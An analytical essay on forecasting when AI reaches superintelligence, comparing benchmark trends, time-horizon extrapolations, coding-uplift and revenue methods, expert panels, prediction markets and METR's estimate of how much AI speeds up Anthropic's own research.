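The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is less prone to saturation because its harder benchmarks still separate the best models when the easy ones no longer do. But an index point doesn't correspond to any particular amount of work. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which agrees with METR's recent figures. A forecaster who uses ECI to date a milestone still has to specify the score it requires, usually by translating from time horizons or some other measure.

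Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether ECI and three other measures had been rising faster than before. The researchers compared eight curves:

- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and for other models
- a line with at most one bend
- a line with a slight logarithmic upward curve
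- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

They fitted each curve to the early data, measured how far it missed the next six months of results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For forecasting, this is a much better test than checking which curve best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly.

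| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| ECI | Strong evidence of acceleration |
| METR 50% horizon (logarithm) | Strong evidence of acceleration |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | Strong evidence of acceleration |
| Index from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding test | No sign of acceleration; a single straight line fits best |

Across the three measures that accelerated, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves also fit individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate.

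WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. AI companies haven't concentrated their training on these conditions, which might explain why progress on the benchmark didn't speed up. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best.

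This is a good reason to forecast the date from the recent slope rather than the average since 2019, so a doubling time near four months is more defensible than seven. It doesn't justify assuming that doublings will keep getting shorter. A one-time increase in the growth rate and a continuing acceleration look much alike over two years of data, but they can give dates several years apart.

### The dispute over faster-than-exponential curves

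The original timeline model behind AI 2027 gave considerable weight to the possibility that progress would keep accelerating. In one of its curves, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, criticized this choice in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

The mathematics shows why it matters. If the first doubling takes four months, then n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 40 months, and at that point the horizon is infinite. Here is how long an AI would take to reach 2,000 hours from two different starting points:

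| Starting horizon | Constant four-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 30 months | 22 months |
| 1 minute | 67 months | 33 months |

If each doubling in capability takes less time than the last, an AI that starts 720 times less capable reaches the target only 11 months later. titotal objected that such a forecast hardly depends on what AI can do today, because the assumed curve determines the date.

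titotal also argued that the curve fits the past poorly. The 2026 figures can illustrate the problem. Run backwards from 12 hours in February 2026, the shrinking schedule reaches 30 seconds in the spring of 2019. GPT-3.5 had that horizon when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. A constant four-month doubling reaches 30 seconds in August 2022, which is far closer. And titotal found the authors' reasons for the curve too thin to carry so much weight.

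Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear explanations, and offered a $500 bounty in thanks. But he did not think they overturned the main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. The case for the trend bending upward is partly conceptual. An AI that can do every coding task a person can do, however long, has an infinite time horizon, so a trend that reaches that point must at some stage rise faster than an exponential. Going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks also probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

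This makes an eventual bend plausible, but it doesn't establish when the bend starts or give a reason to choose 10%. Titotal seems to be right on that narrower point. But events haven't refuted the curve. A commenter in tdo's thread thought GPT-5's 25-minute horizon was strong evidence against it, because the AI 2027 chart showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, by Naam's account, so the chart was only some months too fast. A step up caused by reasoning models would explain that about as well as a continuous acceleration.

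### Coding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Model, the successor to the disputed one, estimates how much effective compute a company would need to build an AC. It then simulates when the company will have that much, given its chips, its staff and the help it gets from AI, instead of extending a line directly through calendar time. The forecast date therefore moves later if companies build data centres more slowly. The model originally used time horizons to set the compute requirement. In August, Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift and revenue as two other ways to set it, and each forecaster chose how much weight to give the three.

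Coding uplift is labour uplift for software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the group extrapolates uplift minus one, the part that AI contributes. The simplest version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

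| Assumption changed | Date of AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift at AC is 32 | September 2028 |

The method's main attraction is that its threshold is easier to understand than a required horizon. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays the forecast date by less than four months. The inputs are weaker. An uplift of 4 comes from an April survey of Anthropic's employees, who seven months earlier had reported 1.25. METR's experiment with developers gave between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this range is too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

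Experiments may eventually replace the surveys. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. This 1.8-fold speed-up compares two models on one task, and the result does not show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

The revenue method's advantage over benchmarks is that it uses audited, or at least reported, revenue figures. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. If AC arrived when that company's annual revenue reached $1 trillion, sixfold annual growth from $50 billion now would take 20 months to get there. The $1 trillion threshold is a guess with very little evidence behind it, and revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how many chips the company sets aside for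 customers.

All three methods gave similar AC dates in August, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because the same people chose the parameters for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

By November, Lifland and colleagues were also extrapolating directly to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). They got mid-2028 from self-reported labour uplift, late 2027 from the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and July or September 2027 from research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments. They also restricted their full model's simulated histories to those in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, the figure they inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The median SAR date in those histories was February 2027, but it moved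 later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May. A single estimate of the current speed-up can therefore change the forecast date substantially, even before anyone models what happens after AI takes over research.

### Compute anchored to the brain

Before there were useful trends in what AI could do, forecasters extrapolated computing power and used biology to estimate how much would be needed. Cotra's 2020 report is the fullest version of this approach. A common estimate is that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's brain performs roughly 10^24 FLOP on the way to adulthood and expertise. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in the course of animal evolution had performed about 10^41 FLOP. Estimates for training a network about as large as the brain, by methods like those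 of current machine learning, fell between these two. Cotra gave each estimate a weight and projected when someone could afford the compute.

The method doesn't depend on benchmarks, which can saturate, and it was one of the few ways to make a numerical forecast when AI could barely write a paragraph. But the lowest and highest anchors are 17 powers of ten apart. Even if effective compute grew tenfold every year, it would reach the highest 17 years after the lowest. Davidson mentions a past training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is already above the lowest anchor, and superintelligence didn't follow. Comparisons with the brain are still useful for checking claims that the required compute is astronomically far away. They are nearly useless for choosing between 2028 and 2032, and evidence from working AI systems deserves far more weight.

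### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and software can score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that such tasks are so unrealistic that the trend reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites differences from real work that METR itself lists. For example, the tasks involve no other people or agents, and few of them punish mistakes. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour workday.

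Data from inside AI companies show that agents' time horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the company's agents went from completing 23% to 46% of research tasks that would take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Their 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work was therefore roughly two and a half hours in October, while the best models' horizon on METR's tasks was about 40 hours. Naam estimates an even larger gap at the 80% level, with real horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with benchmark extrapolations 33 and 41 times as long.

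Witkin overstates the case, though, because real performance is also rising quickly. OpenAI's agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so at that modest success rate the horizon more than doubled in seven months. If researchers gave the agents harder work as the models improved, the true growth was even faster.

The gap's effect on the date depends on whose working hours are used to measure the milestone. Starting from two and a half hours, a 2,000-hour horizon on real work is 9.6 doublings away, which would take until early 2030 at four months per doubling. But METR times outsiders who have never seen the project, and Naam mentions estimates that a specialist could be as much as ten times faster. If 2,000 of METR's hours correspond to 200 hours for an OpenAI employee, only 6.3 doublings are needed and the date moves to late 2028, a few months after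 the simple extrapolation. A forecaster who corrects the starting point for real work but not the threshold will get a date that is too late.

No such conversion works for tasks that depend on judgement. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, at "borderline above the bar"; a year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead the ECI, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). There are still too few of these tasks to fit a trend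 to. The forecaster has to guess how much of AI research consists of them and how soon models will get good at them.

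## Forecasting the date from surveys and forecasters' judgement

Any date for superintelligence includes somebody's guess, because no trend shows how much of AI research depends on judgement or how soon AI will have enough judgement to do it. Surveys, panels and prediction platforms collect such guesses from many people. Most respondents have seen the same benchmark charts, so their answers are mainly useful as estimates of what nobody has measured.

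### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, polls AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. Good Judgment Inc. chooses superforecasters for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Panellists give probabilities or dates and explain them in writing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words of explanation across them.

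The survey behind the June 2026 update ran from 20 April to 11 May. Superforecasters and experts both gave a median chance of 80% that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, or roughly 20% and 60% without the assumption.

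It is not entirely clear what these dates refer to, because the Forecasting Research Institute post describes the milestone in two ways. The main text requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of an occupation's non-physical tasks. A footnote sets a harder standard, beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. Any panellist who had the footnote's version in mind would have given a later date.

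Letting the panel decide whether AGI exists gives the question a clear way to end, but panellists must then forecast each other's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, followed by five years of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2040. According to a discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first results after critics, including titotal, found an error involving a question that asked people to predict other panellists' answers. It is easy to confuse the predicted share of a panel with the probability of an event, but someone who is certain that 30% of a panel will call progress "rapid" hasn't given a 30% chance of rapid progress.

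The panel also underestimated short-term progress. It forecast the longest 80% time horizon of any model by the end of 2026, when the longest at the survey's opening was 1.5 hours. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. The best models were probably close to that by November 2026, since a 50% horizon of about 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about seven if the ratio between the two is the same as for GPT-5. The panel may still be right about 2050, but its date deserves less weight than it had in June.

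Panellists do change their forecasts, but slowly. LEAP asked in 2025 and again in 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. It is right to compare the same people because a change in a group's forecast might come entirely from a change in who is forecasting, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out.

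### Prediction platforms

Metaculus collects probabilities from anyone who signs up, combines them, and scores the forecasters once the answer is known. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Both reward accuracy and work best on questions that will be resolved soon. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) asks for questions that will have an objective answer by the end of 2027 and a source that settles it.

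A question about superintelligence has no clear settlement rule and no near settlement date. The platform has to ask about something narrower, which probably brings the date forward, as the RAND review argued. A platform's date for AGI is therefore best read as a forecast of when its settlement criteria will be met. Traders also have little reason to tie up money until 2045 to correct a bad price. Conditional questions, such as the date if governments don't intervene, are awkward because a market must refund everybody when the condition fails. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives this as one reason markets have been slow to offer them, and also criticizes people for gaming the rules for settling questions.

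### Anthropic's staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compared what Anthropic's employees and the American public expect from AI. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August, and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its staff, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

| Belief | Anthropic staff | US public |
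|---|---|---|
| AI can already carry out and publish a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | About 90% | 38% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |

The 91% is the share of employees who said they expect such a discovery, not the probability that it will happen. If every employee thought it 60% likely, all of them might say they expect it. The question also isn't about superintelligence, because a Nobel-level discovery takes only one success in one field.

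TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* argues that if privileged access to models explained the gap, the two groups would also disagree about what AI can do now. That doesn't quite follow, because employees see successive models before the public does, which could affect their view of the pace of progress without changing their view of current abilities. But selection could produce the same pattern, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company. The company's value also depends heavily on such expectations.

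Using AI explains only part of the difference. The survey listed eight tasks, from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery. TecnoAndroid reports that 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work expected it to manage at least seven of them by 2030, compared with 28% of people who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. The public may be moving closer to the staff's view, as 44% said yes when Morning Consult repeated the Nobel question in September.

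### Patel, Christiano and Erdil

Three people with large audiences set out their dates in November 2026, and their reasons are more informative than the dates.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast features many AI researchers, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Besides reports from inside AI companies, his main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, but in autumn 2026 an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

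Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI does best, which is solving well-defined problems through persistence and ideas from neighbouring fields. He quotes Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI companies hardly need this, because they care much more about whether a training recipe works than about the theory behind it.

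I find the reply only partly convincing. A computer can check a proof with very little computation, while a full-scale test of a training recipe can occupy a data centre for weeks. METR's staff also rejected every AI evaluation that models designed for them. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts that models will be superhuman at engineering large computing clusters within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without making the models dramatically different in nature.

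Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. AI's results in mathematics and computer science, along with METR's report on Anthropic, had changed his mind in the previous two months. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him saying that AI has moved "way faster than I anticipated".

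The one-in-three is best read as a judgement, not the output of a model. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that there is no quantitative model or reference class to consult for the risk of an AI takeover, and that any number is someone's subjective opinion. His date is presumably a subjective opinion too.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is the most sceptical of the three. He discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Patel summarised Erdil's view as about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil himself said 10–20% over three years. His median for full automation is 2040. He doubts the "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself on a fixed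 stock of chips until ten years of progress fit into about six months. He considers it possible but poorly supported so far.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* collects related objections from other sceptics. Each further improvement may be harder to find, and may take exponentially more computing power and money.

Erdil also seems to have moved his date earlier. When Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu in April 2025, the opening segment was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

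### Matching the milestones

| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | No substantial slowdown | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | No slowdown | About 33% within a year |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | None stated | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion giving AI more competent than any expert | None stated | 10–20% before 2029 |
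| Erdil | Full automation | None stated | Median 2040 |
| LEAP experts | AGI, by majority verdict | Before 2100 | Median 2050 |

Christiano's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are close. If the chance stayed at one in three each year, the cumulative chance would reach 1 − (2/3)², or 56%, by November 2028. Comparing Patel's 2030 with Erdil's 2040 exaggerates their disagreement, because full automation requires more than the existence of a very capable system and probably includes physical work.

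Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagree about self-improvement. Kokotajlo puts the probability of an explosion before 2029 above 50%, while the middle of Erdil's range is 15%. To move from 15% to 50%, Erdil would need evidence nearly six times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it isn't. Both think this difference is not huge, since either probability would justify serious preparation. But it matters a good deal for forecasting the 2028 story, which depends on such an explosion.

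A gap also remains between the panel and the individual forecasters. Erdil gives an explosion before 2029 roughly the same probability that the median LEAP expert gave AGI by 2039. The panel's milestone requires less skill, though it adds a cost limit and requires a majority to agree. Some of the gap must come from the six months between the survey and the debate, but the rest looks like real disagreement.

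### What a forecasting record shows

Superforecasters have earned some trust. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research by Mellers and colleagues (2015) showing that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. Such a record is good evidence that a forecaster considers base rates, revises their estimates in sensible steps and doesn't say 95% when they should say 70%.

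A good forecasting record is much weaker evidence of accuracy about superintelligence, which has no base rate and gives forecasters no string of results to learn from. Skill may not carry over even between simpler kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters now match top humans on standard questions, yet about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at conditional ones. People may handle the switch to conditional questions better than those AIs did, but it still seems unwise to assume that their skill will fully carry over to a question unlike any they have been scored on.

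Short-term questions about AI are a better test, and on these many different people have underestimated progress. Superforecasters expected the time horizon to grow more slowly than it did, Cotra and Christiano have both said that they underestimated progress, and even Kokotajlo had given the recent acceleration only about a 4% chance. This shared error is a reason to move everyone's date somewhat earlier, but a poor basis for choosing between the dates.

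Waiting will not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2029 and Erdil gives 15%. If none has happened by then, the result favours Erdil's forecast by only 1.7 to 1 (85 to 50), which is weak evidence. If one has happened, it favours Kokotajlo's by 3.3 to 1 (50 to 15).

### When averaging helps

Averaging forecasts helps because one person's mistakes partly cancel another's, but the result depends on how the average is taken. The midpoint between a median of 2028 and one of 2060 is 2044, a year that neither forecaster may find likely. Averaging the probabilities for each year avoids this. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to confident answers. Averaging probabilities and averaging odds in this way give similar results for forecasts of 50% and 15% (33% and 30%), but quite different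 ones for 50% and 1% (26% and 9%).

The cancelling depends on how far people's errors are independent. Suppose each forecaster's date is typically wrong by ten years. If the errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has a typical error of 10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) years:

| Number of forecasters | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 4 | 5 years | 7.9 years |
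| 25 | 2 years | 7.2 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 7.1 years |

With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred forecasters are worth about two independent ones.

Agreement should also count for less when it comes from a shared source. If two people start at 50% and both move to 70% after reading the same report, their combined estimate should stay at 70%. If they had read unrelated reports instead, their odds of 7 to 3 would multiply to 49 to 9, or about 84%.

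November's forecasters are much closer to the first case. The AI Futures Project shortened its dates on 10 November, five days after METR published its report. Patel followed on the 13th with an essay, citing the report and thanking Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, for help. Patel's interview with Christiano, who also cited the report, appeared on the 16th. A day later, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that the interview had added to his reasons for shortening his own timeline. These four announcements came within eight days and rested largely on one report and one run of mathematical results.

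Forecasters have moved together before. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* follows individuals who have published several forecasts. Of them, only Benjamin Todd moved his forecast earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may have been responding sensibly to the same news. Zvi, however, suspects that many of November's changes correct a failure to update months earlier, when the companies were already describing the same pace.

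Forecasters can reasonably rely on the best available report, but someone combining their forecasts should not count that report again each time another person cites it. They should decide once how much to trust METR, then consider what each forecaster adds. Christiano adds a long history of thinking about takeoff, and Erdil adds a reason for doubt that still stood after three weeks in which everyone else changed their minds.

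## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

In its report on Anthropic, METR estimated how fast the company's models are improving, then guessed how much of the change AI had caused. Outsiders can check a little of the estimate and almost none of the guess, so how far a forecaster should trust the report depends on which part they use.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists what the team saw, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic progress,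 headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items and kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews.

The main estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, the last year's progress would have taken nearly two years.

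Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR added newer, unreleased Anthropic models and got a higher estimate than the 1.7 in the technical document for the company's Haiku 5.5 model. The three added models, whose training runs finished between July and October, also make it much harder to maintain that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. Zvi argues that the public models alone left that reading open.

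The confidence interval covers statistical error within one method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gave two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own scores are the better guide to its progress. METR's overall judgement was "around twice" the old rate, and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

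The index could err in either direction. It concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has improved most, and METR lists reasons Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness, and some growth rates rose again recently.

### The 80% and the missing evidence

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 puts the speed-up from AI alone at about 1.72, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use.

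The public has to take the 80% mostly on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the reasons behind the 80%. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could show other developers how to achieve it. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions match his own.

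Anthropic's public statements appear to understate how much AI speeds up its research, although a company about to sell shares might be expected to exaggerate it. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

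Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation of research plausibly explains the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

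### From doubled progress to tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by well over a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

| Quantity | Assumption needed to reach it | Growth factor |
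|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | AI has roughly doubled its pace | 2 |
| Software progress | Training compute grows no faster than before | 2.5–3, widened to 2–3 |
| Labour uplift at the start | Labour and experiment compute matter equally | 4–9 |
| Labour uplift now | New ideas keep getting harder to find | About 10 |

The implied speed-up in software progress follows from the definition of effective compute, in which better software multiplies the physical computing power used for training. Suppose software and training compute each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If total growth doubles from two units to four and training compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, or three times as much as before. If software had supplied two thirds of the old growth, it would have to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because both the size of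 the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra models this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. With equal powers, software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If compute stays the same, tripling software progress takes nine times the labour.

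The last step is the least certain. As progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so each further gain takes more work. The number of human researchers can't grow fast enough to compensate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift would be about ten after several months, but says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

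Tenfold uplift means that everyone at Anthropic gets ten days of thinking, reading and typing done in each calendar day. This differs from replacing each researcher with a team of ten, since ten people get in each other's way.

The July METR note that put the figure at about 3.5 gives the opinion of one researcher, Thomas Kwa, and others at METR disagree with it. Kwa raises labour to the power 0.55 instead of 0.5 and applies the formula to all progress, so doubling progress takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times the labour. Putting Cotra's 2.5–3 into the same formula gives 5.3 to 7.4. Separating training compute from software therefore explains more of the disagreement than the choice of exponent. Cotra seems right to separate them, because METR is confident that training compute didn't accelerate.

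Cotra's starting point is a little generous, though. If AI accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 instead of 2, software progress has to be 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast, and squaring that gives only 4.2 to 5.8, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. METR's report is compatible with anything from about four to ten.

### Twelvefold, by the staff's own account

Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in interviews and informal Slack polls. The twelvefold figure was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR called the poll answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company.

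The polls may also have measured the wrong thing. Redwood Research says an earlier claim of fourfold uplift should mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee get four hours of work done in each hour, meetings included, without AI. Few respondents to a Slack poll are likely to have pictured that. Someone who writes a script in ten minutes instead of two hours finishes that task twelve times faster, but the script may have been a small part of their week.

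Participants in a May survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had increased the speed of their work by a factor of three, but its value by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) also reviewed a formal survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

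Output is a partial check on these reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa's note for METR converts the figure into an uplift of √8, or about 2.8, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else.

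The uplift depends little on how well extra code can substitute for thinking and running experiments. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must have moved their time away from coding, and eight times the output then implies a very large speed-up per hour of coding. If it is a good substitute, they must be spending nearly all their time coding, and the hourly speed-up is smaller. The two effects nearly cancel over a wide range of assumptions, and the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

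Padding has a larger effect. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, the uplift drops to around two, compared with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5.

Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 4 in March. If the true figure was between 2 and 2.8, they overstated it by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Applying the same correction to the 12 reported in October gives 6 to 8.5, which would be compatible with Cotra's arithmetic. But the models and working habits had changed by then, and nobody knows whether staff still overstated the uplift by the same factor.

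### METR's developer trials

A controlled trial avoids having to ask people how fast they would have been without AI. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, and this error is the best single reason to distrust the Slack polls.

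METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

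Both intervals in the second trial include the possibility that AI had no effect. METR thinks AI probably was helping by then, but considers the results unreliable because the trial lost the people and the tasks that AI helps most. More developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

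Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours without AI and nine with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 83, a speed-up of 1.33. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the totals become 90 and 81 hours, and the measured speed-up falls to 1.11. The bias gets worse as AI improves, because developers find more tasks painful to do without AI.

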